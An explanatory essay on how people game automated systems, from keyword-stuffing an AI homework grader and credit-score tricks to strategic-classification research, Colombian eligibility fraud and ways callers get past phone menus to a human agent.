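# How ordinary users learn to game automated systems, and what this means for testing AI assistants

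## What it means to game an automated system

Automated systems answer phone calls, sort job applications, take down posts and score borrowers. The people who deal with these systems learn how they behave, and some change what they submit to get a better result. The usual word for this is gaming.

A small case from September 2020 illustrates most of what gaming an automated system involves. A twelve-year-old in Los Angeles submitted his first history homework on Edgenuity, an online learning platform, and got 50 out of 100. The mark came back in less than a second, according to Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades*, so his mother, Dana Simmons, concluded that software was doing the marking. The Independent reported that she found by trial and error that two full sentences followed by a string of relevant keywords earned full marks every time, and that she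 posted the method on Twitter. For a question on how Constantinople's location helped the Byzantine empire, the boy added words such as "wealth", "caravan", "ship" and "India", according to Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* (2020).

### Operators, proxies and the line between gaming and improvement

The operator is the organisation that runs an automated system and sets its rules, in this case Edgenuity. Operators usually care about something that software cannot observe directly, such as whether a pupil understands Byzantine trade. So the software checks a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the operator cares about. Edgenuity's proxy was the presence of certain words.

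Human judges use proxies too. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, call the quality behind the proxy the "key characteristic" and argue that nobody can measure it directly. A lender can't observe in advance whether an applicant will repay, and even a breath test measures alcohol, although the law is meant to address impairment. The only way to avoid proxies is to stop distinguishing between people, by using a lottery or a queue. Machines are more rigid and consistent than human judges, which makes a trick more worth learning.

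Gaming means changing the data a system receives to get a better result, without changing what the operator wants to measure. Improvement means changing what is being measured, so that the person deserves the better result. Bambauer and Zarsky illustrate the difference with a health score based on food purchases and data from a Fitbit, a wearable activity tracker. Someone who starts exercising and eats well has improved, while someone who buys carrots without eating them and straps the Fitbit to the dog has gamed the score.

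The line between gaming and improvement is harder to draw here than in the case of the dog. Bambauer and Zarsky say a would-be home buyer is gaming the system if he starts using credit cards and paying them off, because, they argue, this doesn't make anyone a more responsible debtor. Cofone and Strandburg, in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, consider a borrower who starts paying her debts on time because she has learned that it raises her score, and they think she has learned good financial behaviour. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the technical literature, also treats paying off debt as genuine improvement. The disagreement is about a question of fact, whether the new behaviour makes later repayment more likely. Paying down a debt leaves the borrower owing less whatever the motive, so "improvement" seems the better word for it. Opening a credit card one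 doesn't need is closer to the line.

Writers also differ on whether lying counts as gaming. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave its name to the mathematical study of decision rules whose subjects change their data in response. It uses "gaming" only for methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) includes lying, as when a parent misreports a child's age to a school's admissions model. The wider use is more useful because a lie separates the score from the truth just as a legal trick does. Whether the user behaved honestly can remain a separate question.

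### Goodhart's law

A proxy tends to become a worse measure once people aim at it. The economist Charles Goodhart made this observation about monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it the wording quoted in FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Hardt and colleagues explain gaming with an example about books. Children from homes with many books do better at school, so a school could in theory use the number of books to choose its pupils. Parents who hear of this can fill an attic with unread books, without changing how well their children would do. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 50 of 100 applicants come from homes with many books. Of these, 40 would do well (80%), compared with 20 of the other 50 (40%). Now 30 of the families without many books, whose children are typical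 of that group, buy more. The school sees 80 homes with many books, and 52 of those children would do well (65%). When the last 20 families do the same, every applicant has many books and 60% would do well, so the school can no longer use books to tell applicants apart.

Goodhart's law describes a tendency for proxies to fail, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of the ways this happens. The gap between proxy and goal may start to matter once people select on the proxy; the relationship between them may change at the extremes; the proxy may never have caused the goal, so increasing it does not advance the goal; or people may game the proxy. The attic example combines the last two, since unread books do not produce good pupils and the parents exploit the school's reliance on books as a proxy.

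Selecting cases by a proxy can keep raising the average value of the goal even as the proxy becomes less informative. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy, M = G + ξ, and ask what happens to the average G among cases where M exceeds a rising threshold. In the benign form, both goal and discrepancy follow a bell curve and the goal varies more. The average G then keeps rising with the threshold, although the correlation between M and G among the selected cases shrinks to zero. In the strong form, the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous values are rare but not negligible, and large discrepancies go with small values of G. The average G then falls towards its minimum as the threshold rises. The model doesn't include people responding to the rule, so it can't predict what gamers will do. But it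 gives a reason to ask how far a proxy can diverge from its goal, and the two can diverge widely when an answer box rewards only keywords.

### Four manoeuvres

A user can bypass the system's decision and still get what they want. The main example is callers who find a way past a phone menu to a human agent. Job applicants more often add what the system rewards, as the boy did. They put keywords from the job advertisement into a résumé that an applicant tracking system (software that stores, searches and often ranks applications) will process. On social media, users commonly disguise what the system penalises, for instance by respelling a word that automated moderation would catch. Credit scores offer the clearest case of borrowing someone else's record. In piggybacking, a person joins someone else's credit card account to gain its payment history.

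Bambauer and Zarsky instead divide gaming into avoidance, altered conduct, altered input and obfuscation. Avoidance means bypassing the system. Altered conduct means changing what you do, which the system then records correctly, while altered input means falsifying the record. They concede that the boundary between these two is blurred, since a step counter worn by a dog records steps that did happen. Obfuscation means flooding a system with misleading data. It often takes many people, and the motive is usually protest. It is less useful to people who just want a better result for themselves. In one case, more than a million Facebook users checked in at Standing Rock, the site of a pipeline protest, because of a rumour that police were using check-ins to identify protesters.

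Cofone and Strandburg think that little gaming is practical. They argue that outside law enforcement, people seldom avoid a system, because they want something from it, and that most people cannot alter data the operator takes from third parties. Phone menus and credit files fit this argument poorly. A caller wants the agent behind the menu and may have no use for the menu itself. Piggybacking on someone else's credit account puts a good history into a third party's records without anyone breaking into a database.

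### The cycle of trial and response

Users seldom know the rule in advance, so they guess. Researchers use the term "folk theory" for a user's own, often untested, account of how a system decides. Simmons guessed from a mark that arrived too fast for a teacher to have given it. The user then tries something, sees the result, and keeps the trick or drops it. Edgenuity's instant marking made this step about as quick as it can be.

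After Simmons tweeted, it emerged that other pupils had their own tricks. According to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*, more than 20,000 US schools use the platform, and some pupils got a perfect score by copying the question into the answer box. One student quoted by The Independent had entered keywords when "completely clueless" and found that it worked more often than not. These accounts come from people whose tricks worked, and pupils whose tricks failed had less reason to talk to a journalist. The reports therefore establish that the marking could be gamed, but they are little evidence of how many pupils gamed it.

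Bambauer and Zarsky list ways an operator can respond to gaming. It can add more proxies or some randomness, change the model often, collect the same facts from several sources, or rely on things people cannot easily change, such as their employment or postcode. After people put step counters on pets and machines, the makers improved the sensors, which also reduced accidental overcounting. An operator can also reveal less. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy a weak defence because outsiders can often learn the rule from its outcomes, as the Simmons family roughly did using only marks. Some operators also set rules for their users. *The incompatible incentives of private sector AI* (2019) warns that such "guardrails", if left to the operators, may become arbitrary and restrictive controls on how people behave.

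Gaming can also help an operator learn which predictors to rely on. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming Helps!*, imagine a university whose old records show that high school grades and the make of car parents drive to the visit day both predict success. If the university gives weight to cars, families rent fancy ones, the link between cars and success weakens, and the university's next formula relies on cars less. Giving weight to grades has the opposite effect, because pupils who work harder at school do better afterwards. The university can make this correction only if it later sees how its students did, and a program that just marks homework answers doesn't get that information. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) argues that an operator who anticipates users' responses can get more of them to choose improvement over manipulation.

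### Ordinary users and professional attackers

Spammers and fraud rings go through the same cycle, with more skill and more to gain. Changing a record in somebody else's database takes specialised knowledge, and Cofone and Strandburg add that fooling a complex model may require coordinated changes to many features at once. A parent can't do that, but can discover that a text box rewards keywords. In Bambauer and Zarsky's example, a drug ring that has worked out what makes police stop a car could send out decoy cars with no drugs in them, but nobody would spend that much to improve a history grade.

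Ordinary users' interests also conflict only partly with the operator's. Early mathematical work on spam and intrusion treated the contest as zero-sum, meaning that any gain for one side was a loss for the other. Hardt and colleagues object that this fits school admissions badly, because both sides benefit when a good student gets into a good college.

Ordinary users' strength is their numbers. Someone who fools a gullible human examiner spoils one decision, but an unmodified model, as Cofone and Strandburg point out, returns the same result whenever it receives the same input. An interviewer might notice that every candidate has started wearing a suit, but the model cannot detect such a change. A crude trick that would hardly interest a professional can therefore do real damage once a few thousand pupils know it.

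### Whether gaming is wrong

A reader commenting on *Hacking AI-Graded Tests* (2020), a Schneier on Security blog post about the Edgenuity case, objected to the word "cheating". The reader argued that a pupil who mentions puppies because the teacher likes them has done nothing wrong, and that if anyone is cheating, it is the teacher who gives marks for puppies. On this view, whoever chose the proxy is at fault.

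Cofone and Strandburg argue more convincingly that fooling a system can correct its mistakes. Suppose the policy is to parole anyone who is unlikely to be violent, but the software predicts rearrest for any offence. A prisoner who is unlikely to be violent but has a drug addiction lies about the addiction, gets a low score and goes free. The software has mispredicted her rearrest, but she is someone the policy was meant to parole. They accept that not everyone will sympathise with her. Their other example is easier to sympathise with, a job applicant who alters a name because the system learned from biased hiring decisions. Bambauer and Zarsky add that gaming gives people some control over how others judge them, and a way to protest.

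The operator's aim may not be to help the user. Companies can judge a phone menu by its containment rate, the share of calls that end without reaching a human agent. A caller who gives up counts towards that rate. If she gets around the menu and reaches an agent, she lowers the rate but may get her problem solved.

Gaming can also hurt people who do not do it. Bambauer and Zarsky argue that less accurate credit scores lead to tighter credit overall, which harms honest borrowers. Gaming takes information, time and money, which generally favours the wealthy and well educated, although poorer people sometimes have more time or a stronger motive. Some people will not lie even when the lie is legal and harms nobody. Defences against gaming can do harm too. Bechavod and colleagues cite research in which rules made harder to game force even qualified people to spend effort on manipulation in order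 to pass. Both sides also spend effort on moves and countermoves that make nobody a better borrower or employee.

Whether gaming a system is defensible depends largely on whether the system's original decision was right. If the boy's 50 was too low for a decent answer, his first list of keywords corrected an error. His later perfect marks are harder to defend, since by his mother's account he "went from an F to an A+ without learning a thing". Short answers were only a small part of the work on the platform, so the harm was probably modest. But correcting an error justifies gaming only for people the system has misjudged, and a trick posted on Twitter works just as well for everyone else.

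## A model of users who respond to the rule that judges them

Once a trick is public, an operator has to expect that anyone who would gain from it will use it. Strategic classification starts from that expectation and asks which rule the operator should choose. Hardt and colleagues describe a game with two moves. The operator goes first and publishes a rule f, which accepts or rejects people on the basis of their features x, meaning the data the system receives about them. A user sees the rule and can replace x with other features x′, at a cost c(x, x′). She picks the x′ that gives the largest value of

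f(x′) − c(x, x′),

which is what the decision is worth to her minus what the change costs. The operator knows she will do this. It chooses f so that its decisions about the changed features are, as often as possible, the right decisions about the original ones. Economists call this a Stackelberg game: one player commits to a move and the other replies after seeing it.

In this invented example, a lender approves anyone who scores at least 60 points. Approval is worth $150 to an applicant, and each extra point costs $10 to fake. There is one applicant at each whole-number true score, and only those with a true score of 60 or more will repay. An applicant at 50 spends $100 to reach 60 and comes out $50 ahead. One at 40 would have to spend $200, so she doesn't fake any points. An applicant at 45 would break even. If we assume that she goes ahead, everyone from 45 up now passes. The lender made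 no mistakes before applicants faked points, but now it approves 15 people who won't repay.

Raising the bar to 75 fixes this. Only applicants whose true scores are 60 or higher can reach it, so exactly the right people pass again. Some applicants still fake their scores, but the higher bar allows for that.

With one score and one price per point, the right bar is easy to find. Real rules combine many features, and Hardt and colleagues show that the difficulty of finding a good rule then depends on the costs. They give an efficient method for "separable" costs, where c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}. The starting point x and the destination x′ each have a value, and the cost of moving is the destination's value minus the starting point's, or zero if that is negative. The lender's prices have this form. For costs in general, finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm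 does it in reasonable time on large problems. They also tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of what spammers lose by changing their messages. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the estimate was partly wrong. However, they modelled the gaming, so the experiment did not test how real spammers would respond.

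### What the higher bar costs honest applicants

An honest applicant who scores 62 qualified for a loan under the old bar without spending anything to raise her score. Now she has to spend $130 to fake 13 points and get a loan she deserved all along. If she refuses to fake them, or doesn't know she needs to, she gets no loan.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls this kind of cost the social burden. It is the least that each person who deserves to be accepted would have to spend to be accepted, averaged over all such people. Take five creditworthy applicants who score 62, 66, 70, 74 and 80. With the bar at 60, their burden is zero. With the bar at 75, they need to spend $130, $90, $50, $10 and nothing, an average of $56. A bar of 68 would reduce the average to $16, but it would also let in the seven applicants who score 53 to 59 and won't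 repay.

The same conflict arises with other numbers. Milli and colleagues assume that it takes more effort to move further towards looking like a good risk, and none to look like a worse one. They then prove that any bar that works better against gaming than the operator's original bar also increases the social burden. As the bar rises, accuracy climbs to a peak and then declines, while the burden never falls. Hardt and colleagues look for the rule at this peak, which is the most accurate but also has the highest burden of any rule worth considering. Milli and colleagues want operators to consider the bars between the original and the peak. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) shows how to do this during training, by adding a term that controls how much accuracy the operator gives up for better social outcomes.

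The burden can also fall unevenly. Suppose some applicants pay $15 for each fake point because they have less time or less help. An applicant in this group who scores 62 would have to spend $195 to get a loan worth $150 to her, so she gives up, even though she would have repaid it. Milli and colleagues prove that disadvantaged groups can bear more of the burden, and that the gap widens as the operator becomes more accurate.

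Unequal costs hurt the lender as well. At $15 a point, an applicant will fake at most 10 points, so a bar of 75 turns away creditworthy people in this group who would score 60 to 64 without faking. A bar of 70 would treat this group correctly but let in people from 55 up who can fake points more cheaply, so no single bar sorts both groups correctly. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) makes the general point that gaming destroys information when some people are better at it than others. If everyone finds gaming equally easy, it shifts everybody's data by the same amount and the data predict as well as before, though people may still waste a lot of effort.

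### Keeping the rule secret

The lender could keep the bar secret. This solves the problem without harming anyone if applicants then do nothing, but they may try to work out where the bar is. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies an operator that has already adjusted its rule to account for gaming and also keeps it secret, while users estimate the rule from other people's results. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the operator's error rate when users respond to their estimate, minus its error rate when they respond to the true rule. If the price is positive, the operator would have made fewer errors by publishing the rule.

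A small error in the estimate can have a large effect. Suppose the secret bar is 75 and applicants think it is 73. Those from 60 to 72 pay to reach 73, those at 73 and 74 assume they already pass, and the lender refuses them all. The estimate is wrong about only two scores, but 15 creditworthy applicants lose their loans. Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose result changes in this way the "enlargement set", and prove that everyone in it would have passed if the rule had been public. Guessing too high does less damage here. If applicants think the bar is 77, only those at 60 and 61 give up, although many others pay for points they don't need.

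The price of opacity can be negative, because a user's wrong guess about the rule sometimes cancels one of the operator's own errors. But in experiments on a large set of loan requests, Ghalme and colleagues found that it could be quite high, and that secrecy disproportionately harmed users with few social connections. They compared secret and public versions of a rule that already allows for gaming, so their results give no reason to publish a bar of 60 that nobody has worked out.

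### Randomising the decision

The lender could also announce the method but leave part of it to chance. Suppose it tosses a coin for each application to decide whether the bar is 60 or 75. Reaching 60 now buys only an even chance of approval, worth $75, so applicants below 53 no longer pay to raise their scores. Those from 53 to 59 still pay, and half of them get loans. For those from 60 to 67, reaching 75 isn't worth the money, so they spend nothing and half of them are rejected. Applicants from 68 to 74 pay to reach 75, which guarantees approval. The lender can expect 7.5 mistakes, compared with 15 when the bar was 60.

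The applicant at 62 saves her $130 but has an even chance of losing the loan. A fixed public bar of 68 would work about as well for the lender, with seven mistakes, all bad loans. Björkegren and colleagues also object that randomising defeats much of the purpose of transparency, which is to let people know how an operator evaluates them.

Uncertainty doesn't always discourage gaming, either. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, a later version of their paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) consider payments that rise smoothly with the score, with no pass mark. In that case, users who care only about their average payment game an uncertain rule as much as a known one, and uncertainty reduces gaming only if users dislike risk.

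### Rewarding improvement

In all these cases, applicants spend money only to look like better risks. Suppose they can also raise their scores by paying down debt, which costs $12 a point and makes them correspondingly better risks. While fake points cost $10, nobody pays down debt. But if the lender checks its records more carefully and raises the cost of a fake point to $20, paying down debt becomes the cheaper way to pass. An applicant at 50 spends $120 on her debt, reaches 60 and now repays her loan. The lender can keep the bar at 60, and the applicant at 62 spends nothing.

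This is the best outcome for both sides, but to achieve it the lender has to know which behaviours cause people to repay, whereas an ordinary scoring model needs only a correlation. The lender also has to pay for the checks. Björkegren and colleagues found in simulations that throwing out easily manipulated behaviours also removed useful information, which in some cases made the predictions worse. Most behaviours can be manipulated with enough effort, so they recommend giving the easily manipulated ones less weight instead of dropping them.

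### Retraining and performative prediction

Many operators refit their rule when it stops working, but each new rule changes the data they will use to fit the next one. Perdomo and colleagues named this subject "performative prediction" in 2020. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. Gaming is only one way this can happen. For example, a forecast of a severe epidemic may lead people to protect themselves and so make the epidemic milder.

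The lender's case shows how retraining can go wrong. With the bar at 60, a crowd of 16 applicants appears to score exactly 60, and 15 of them default. The lender refits its rule and moves the bar to 61, and the crowd moves to 61 too. This repeats until the bar reaches 67, when the crowd consists of people whose true scores run from 52 to 67, and half of them repay. Refusing them all would now produce as many mistakes as accepting them, so the lender stops there, still making eight bad loans, and never reaches 75, where it would make none.

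Even a lender that began with a bar of 75 might not keep it. Its data would show no applicants between 60 and 74, and everyone at 75 would repay. A bar of 60 would fit those data equally well, and adopting it would start the process again. Björkegren and colleagues also note that an operator that trains a standard rule on data gathered under a well-chosen one may learn a different rule and lose the original.

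In another simulation with three behaviours, the most predictive behaviour was the easiest to manipulate, and half the population could manipulate all three ten times as easily as the rest. The standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded. Refitting the rule gave the gamed behaviour almost no weight and reduced the error to about 1,500. But people then stopped gaming that behaviour, so it looked informative again and the next refit restored its weight. The rule was still alternating between these two weightings after a thousand rounds. A rule that accounted from the start for how easily people could manipulate each behaviour had an error of about 7.

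Björkegren and colleagues chose those numbers to make gaming very damaging. In simulations based on real phone data, retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse, slightly for one prediction and substantially for another. Retraining has the advantage that the operator doesn't need to know anyone's costs. But the operator learns about gaming through the rule's bad decisions, which are tolerable when ranking web pages but expensive for a lender.

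### The Kenyan phone experiment

The phone data came from an experiment that Björkegren and colleagues ran in Nairobi with 1,557 smartphone owners. They built an app that imitated "digital credit" lenders, which decide whom to lend to based on how people use their phones. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, so they paid people for appearing to be a certain type of person. One offer was up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, then about $10, if the app guessed that the participant was a high earner. Changing how many calls a person makes doesn't raise their income, so any response to this offer was gaming.

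The experiment had three stages. For some weeks participants used their phones normally, which showed how calls and texts related to income and other traits. In other weeks the researchers measured how hard each behaviour was to manipulate by paying participants to change just one, for example with 12 shillings for each incoming call. The number of texts sent was the easiest to manipulate, and was 49 times as responsive to payment as the number of people called during the working day.

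The researchers used these costs to build a rule that anticipated gaming. In their model, someone whose natural behaviour is x responds to a rule with weights β by moving to x + C⁻¹β, where C describes the costs. The change doubles if the reward for a behaviour doubles, and halves if its cost doubles. A standard method picks the weights that best predict income from x, while the robust method picks those that best predict it from the changed behaviour, x + C⁻¹β. The standard rule for income deducted 0.395 cents per text sent. The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents and put some of the weight on evening texts, which were harder to manipulate.

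In the last stage, participants faced either the standard or the robust rule. Some knew only what the app was estimating. Others also saw the formula in everyday language, with a calculator. In the example that Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) give in their online appendix, the payment starts at 200 shillings, rises by 5 for every ten calls made and falls by 1 for every ten texts sent. The table shows the typical error across all the traits, in dollars per weekly payment.

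| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to game | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Formula secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Formula disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule made it 23% less accurate. If the operator switched to the robust rule at the same time, the loss was 9.3%. The difference between the two disclosed rules is statistically significant across all traits together (p = 0.021), but not for income alone.

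This is good evidence that ordinary people will game a rule they understand, and that an operator can partly prepare for it. It is weaker evidence of how much they would do so unprompted, because participants could see the formula and the researchers had discussed with them, when they joined, how to change each kind of behaviour. The rules were also weak, since phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income.

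Even the robust rule was more accurate when secret, so secrecy did better here than the work of Ghalme and colleagues might suggest. This is probably because participants had little opportunity to learn the formula. Their challenges changed from week to week, and nobody who had seen the formula for a trait later faced a secret rule for the same trait. A lender whose customers share information for years can't count on them having so little opportunity to learn its rule.

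### Colombia's poverty score

In Colombia, unlike in Kenya, the people who responded to the rule were mostly not the people it judged. During the 1990s the government began to score households from 0 (poorest) to 100, using interviews about things such as their housing, schooling and income. Urban families with 47 points or fewer qualified for subsidised health insurance. Local authorities interviewed the households and processed the answers. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet.

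Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the eligibility scores of about 18 million people. From 1998, far more families scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap grew in the following years. General household surveys, in which people had nothing to gain from a low score, showed no such gap, so it is hard to explain by the 1999 recession or a quirk in the formula.

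Much of the evidence suggests that officials falsified answers, though households could also have lied, and there were stories of people hiding possessions and even borrowing children. Camacho and Conover found around 415,000 people whose families had almost the same answers as another family interviewed in the same place and month, and 97% of these people fell below the cutoff. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. All had a score of 31, the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor and data entry clerk. They came from different neighbourhoods, so it is very unlikely that neighbours copying from one another produced the matching answers.

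The officials seem to have changed scores to win votes. The jump at the cutoff was larger where mayoral elections were closer, but only in the six months before a vote. Before the formula became public, many people thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and some local politicians arranged for more interviews around elections. In the published version of the paper, Camacho and Conover (2011) call this earlier behaviour strategic and the later changes to scores corrupt. They roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, at a cost of around 7% of the health and social security budget.

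The model's basic logic holds, since knowing the formula made cheating easier and people cheated more where they had more to gain. But the lender's remedy would have worked badly. A stricter cutoff, set to allow for the cheating, would have taken insurance away from poor families whose local officials were honest, and those families couldn't have regained it by cheating. The government instead introduced a new questionnaire and a secret formula in 2003, and it restricted interviews before elections in certain municipalities. Secrecy was a reasonable response to officials who had used the formula, but Camacho and Conover cite later research that found individuals manipulating the new system.

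### Where real users depart from the model

The user in the model knows the rule, knows how hard each change would be for her and makes the best choice. Milli and colleagues think it unlikely that real people do this. In Kenya, participants who had to guess how a high earner uses a phone made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, although the rule rewarded more calls and fewer texts. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out no change. Across all the secret rules, only 39% of the estimated changes went in the direction that paid, compared with 75% when the formula was disclosed. So a user who doesn't know the rule may waste her effort or even hurt her chances.

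Kenyan participants also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Those at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy as those at the 10th. People who described themselves as good with technology had an advantage of only 9%, so most of the difference came from things the researchers could not observe, and an operator would struggle to correct for it. An operator also cannot easily find out how hard behaviour is to change by asking. When Björkegren and colleagues had 171 people, including researchers and the staff of the centre that ran the experiment, predict how Kenyans would respond, the difficulty implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty.

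The most important departure from the model may be that many people do not respond at all. Neither study measures how many. The Kenyan averages could come from a few people who changed a lot or from many who changed a little, and in Colombia officials did much of the gaming. The number matters a great deal, because an operator that assumes everyone is gaming its system can do more damage than the gaming would. Suppose only a third of the lender's applicants are willing to fake. With the bar at 60, the lender makes five bad loans, to a third of the 15 people between 45 and 59. With the bar at 75, it refuses ten people who would have repaid, the honest two thirds of those between 60 and 74. If a bad loan and a wrongful refusal count equally, the lender does better to leave the bar at 60 than to raise it to any point up to 75, as long as fewer than half of applicants would fake.

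## How callers get past phone menus to a person

Unlike the studies in Kenya and Colombia, surveys about phone menus have asked people directly whether they try to get around the system, and most say they do. Callers usually want to reach someone who can solve their problem, while the organization running the menu wants fewer callers to reach a person.

### How a phone menu works

The industry calls a phone menu interactive voice response, or IVR. A recording reads the options, and the caller presses a key or speaks. Each key sends its own tone, which the software matches to a branch of the menu. A branch leads to more options, a self-service task such as hearing a balance, or a queue for an agent. If the caller speaks, one program turns the speech into text and another matches the text to a destination.

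Rojas-Galeano (2025), in *Beyond IVR Touch-Tones*, tested how well a language model can do this matching. Companies keep their menus private, so he used one model to draft a menu with 23 destinations for an imaginary telecoms company, and another to write 920 customer queries. A third model chose the right destination for 77% to 89% of the queries, depending on how he presented the menu and whether he included reworded queries. The queries were typed and artificial, and the model was a small one from 2025, so these figures are only a rough guide to real calls.

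In the imaginary menu, the number of key presses needed to reach an agent also depends on the reason for the call. The first level offers billing, technical help and new services. A caller who wants to buy something presses 3 and then 9 to reach a sales representative, while one whose internet has failed needs three key presses. Pressing zero never leads to a person, and at the first level it only repeats the options.

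Operators build menus like this mainly to save money. McKinsey's *Getting the best customer service from your IVR* describes a North American financial institution whose menu fulfils more than ten million requests a year, about half of all its calls. This saves around $100 million, or just under $10 a request. Rob McDougall, who heads a contact-centre software company, told CX Dive that staff make up about 70% of a call centre's costs. McKinsey adds that most menus are designed to keep every caller away from agents, whatever the reason for the call.

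### Why the tricks work

Pressing zero reaches a person if the designer has linked that key to an agent, though the recording may not mention this option. Saying "agent" works if the software treats the word as a request for a person. Repeating it can help when the system answers the first request with another question but transfers callers who insist.

Silence works for a different reason. The software can't route someone who gives it nothing to match, so the designer must either end the call or pass it to a person. Ending it would cut off people with a bad line or a speech impairment, so a system may transfer callers after a few failed attempts. McKinsey found consumer websites that advised people to "mumble" or "press nothing and wait", which makes them look like callers who can't use the menu. The sites also suggested cursing, which may work because the software can't match the words.

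Other callers pick a queue where someone is likely to answer, such as sales. A company can lose a sale when a new customer hangs up, so it has a reason to staff that line well. Choosing Spanish, another tip on McKinsey's list, may lead to a shorter queue with agents who also speak English. In The Conversation's *Customer service on hold*, a woman in her thirties described pretending not to speak English. These tricks give the menu false information about what callers need, and they can backfire if a sales agent has to transfer them to another queue.

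Callers can skip the menu by dialing the direct number of the desk or department they need. Some websites make a business of publishing lists of these numbers. A number works until the company changes it or puts a menu on it. Many people the researchers interviewed for The Conversation's article also opened a live chat with the company while on hold.

Pressing zero is hardly gaming when the system's operator has provided that option, since the caller is only asking for a person. Staying silent or claiming to be a new customer in order to reach one is closer to gaming.

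### How many callers use them

*Nearly 90% of People Prefer Speaking to a Live Customer Service Agent* (Panko, 2019) gives the most detailed figures on particular tricks. Clutch, a company that reviews business services, surveyed 501 people who had called a business at least three times in six months. When they couldn't reach a person, 70% pressed zero and 65% said words like "agent". Because the survey covered only frequent callers, it may overstate how common the tricks are among people who call less often. It also relied on people's own accounts and didn't measure how often the tricks worked. Panko told Clabaugh, in *Businesses love phone menus. People hate them*, that the tricks "aren't proven to work every time".

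eGain's *State of IVR Customer Experience* reports similar behaviour among 500 people who had used a phone menu in the previous year. In that survey, 60% said they often or very often tried to "zero out" to an agent, and another 26% did so somewhat often. But eGain sells customer service software, and it presents its results in a way that makes menus look bad. Its headline says 88% found the menu "not intelligent enough", which includes the 50% who called it somewhat intelligent.

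Academic researchers have studied callers' attitudes to phone menus more than the tricks they use to get past them. James Katz led a 1997 study of how people reacted to the menus. Almost twenty years later, colleagues of his surveyed 1,321 people matched to the US population, interviewed 50 and ran three focus groups, with funding from an industry group. They reported in The Conversation that 90% wanted a live agent at the start of a customer service contact and 83% had reached one by the end. Those who got through may have used a trick, followed the menu or waited, so the 83% doesn't measure how often tricks work.

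Callers still try to get past automated systems when an AI agent answers the phone. A 2026 poll of 1,001 US adults for Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service, found that more than half had tried to get around a chatbot. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that 43.9% of those who had tried yelled "human" or "person" at AI agents on the phone. That is more than a fifth of everyone polled, although the article's summary says "most Americans" do it.

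Call counts are more informative than people's memories. In Riverside, California, callers to the city's non-emergency line can press 1 for a city employee or 2 for an AI assistant called Rivy. TechSpot's *A California city built a $50,000 AI for its 311 line* (2026) reports that Rivy had handled 8,919 calls and city operators about 129,000, which puts Rivy's share at about 6.5%. The article doesn't say whether both counts cover the same period, and some callers may press 1 because it comes first. But the gap is so large that many callers probably prefer a person when they can reach one without a trick.

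None of these figures come from following the same callers over several calls. An operator's records could show whether someone who got through by pressing zero in March presses it sooner in June, but Rojas-Galeano notes that researchers can rarely get such data. In the nearest evidence, a Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 customers, only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. There is very little public evidence of how callers change their behaviour as they learn, since people may not do what they say in a survey.

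### Why people avoid starting with a chatbot

Callers who skip the machine may just dislike machines, or they may expect to end up in the agent's queue anyway. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) designed experiments to separate these explanations. They first asked 400 people about recent customer service contacts. Most chatbot users had waited less than a minute, but only 34% to 42% got their problem solved, compared with 79% to 87% of those who dealt with a live agent. The two groups may have had different problems, so the gap doesn't measure how much worse chatbots are at the same task.

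In the first experiment, participants chose between queuing for an agent, who always resolved the request, and using a chatbot, which answered at once but had a known chance of failing. If the chatbot failed, they had to queue for an agent. If every stage takes 20 seconds, the agent route takes 40 seconds, 20 in the queue and 20 being served. Starting with a chatbot that succeeds three times in four takes 30 seconds on average, because the 20 seconds with the chatbot are followed by a one-in-four chance of another 40.

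Each participant made 33 such choices and then had to sit through three of them, picked at random, before they could leave with their pay. The analysis covered 597 people. Even when the chatbot was faster on average, the share of people who chose it was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than if everyone had minimised their expected time.

Kagan and colleagues then removed the labels, so participants saw only two unnamed ways of waiting. The reluctance remained, and putting the labels back lowered use of the chatbot by at most about ten points. In a separate test, 100 people chose between two identical processes that might end in a transfer, one starting with a "chatbot" and the other with a "live agent". They split 51 to 49. Most of the reluctance therefore came from the process, because people disliked both the uncertainty and the prospect of a second stage. The chatbot label made a clear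 difference only when the waits were longer.

Real transfers can be worse than those in the experiment. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) notes that customers often have to start again with the agent after a chatbot fails, which it calls a "cold" transfer.

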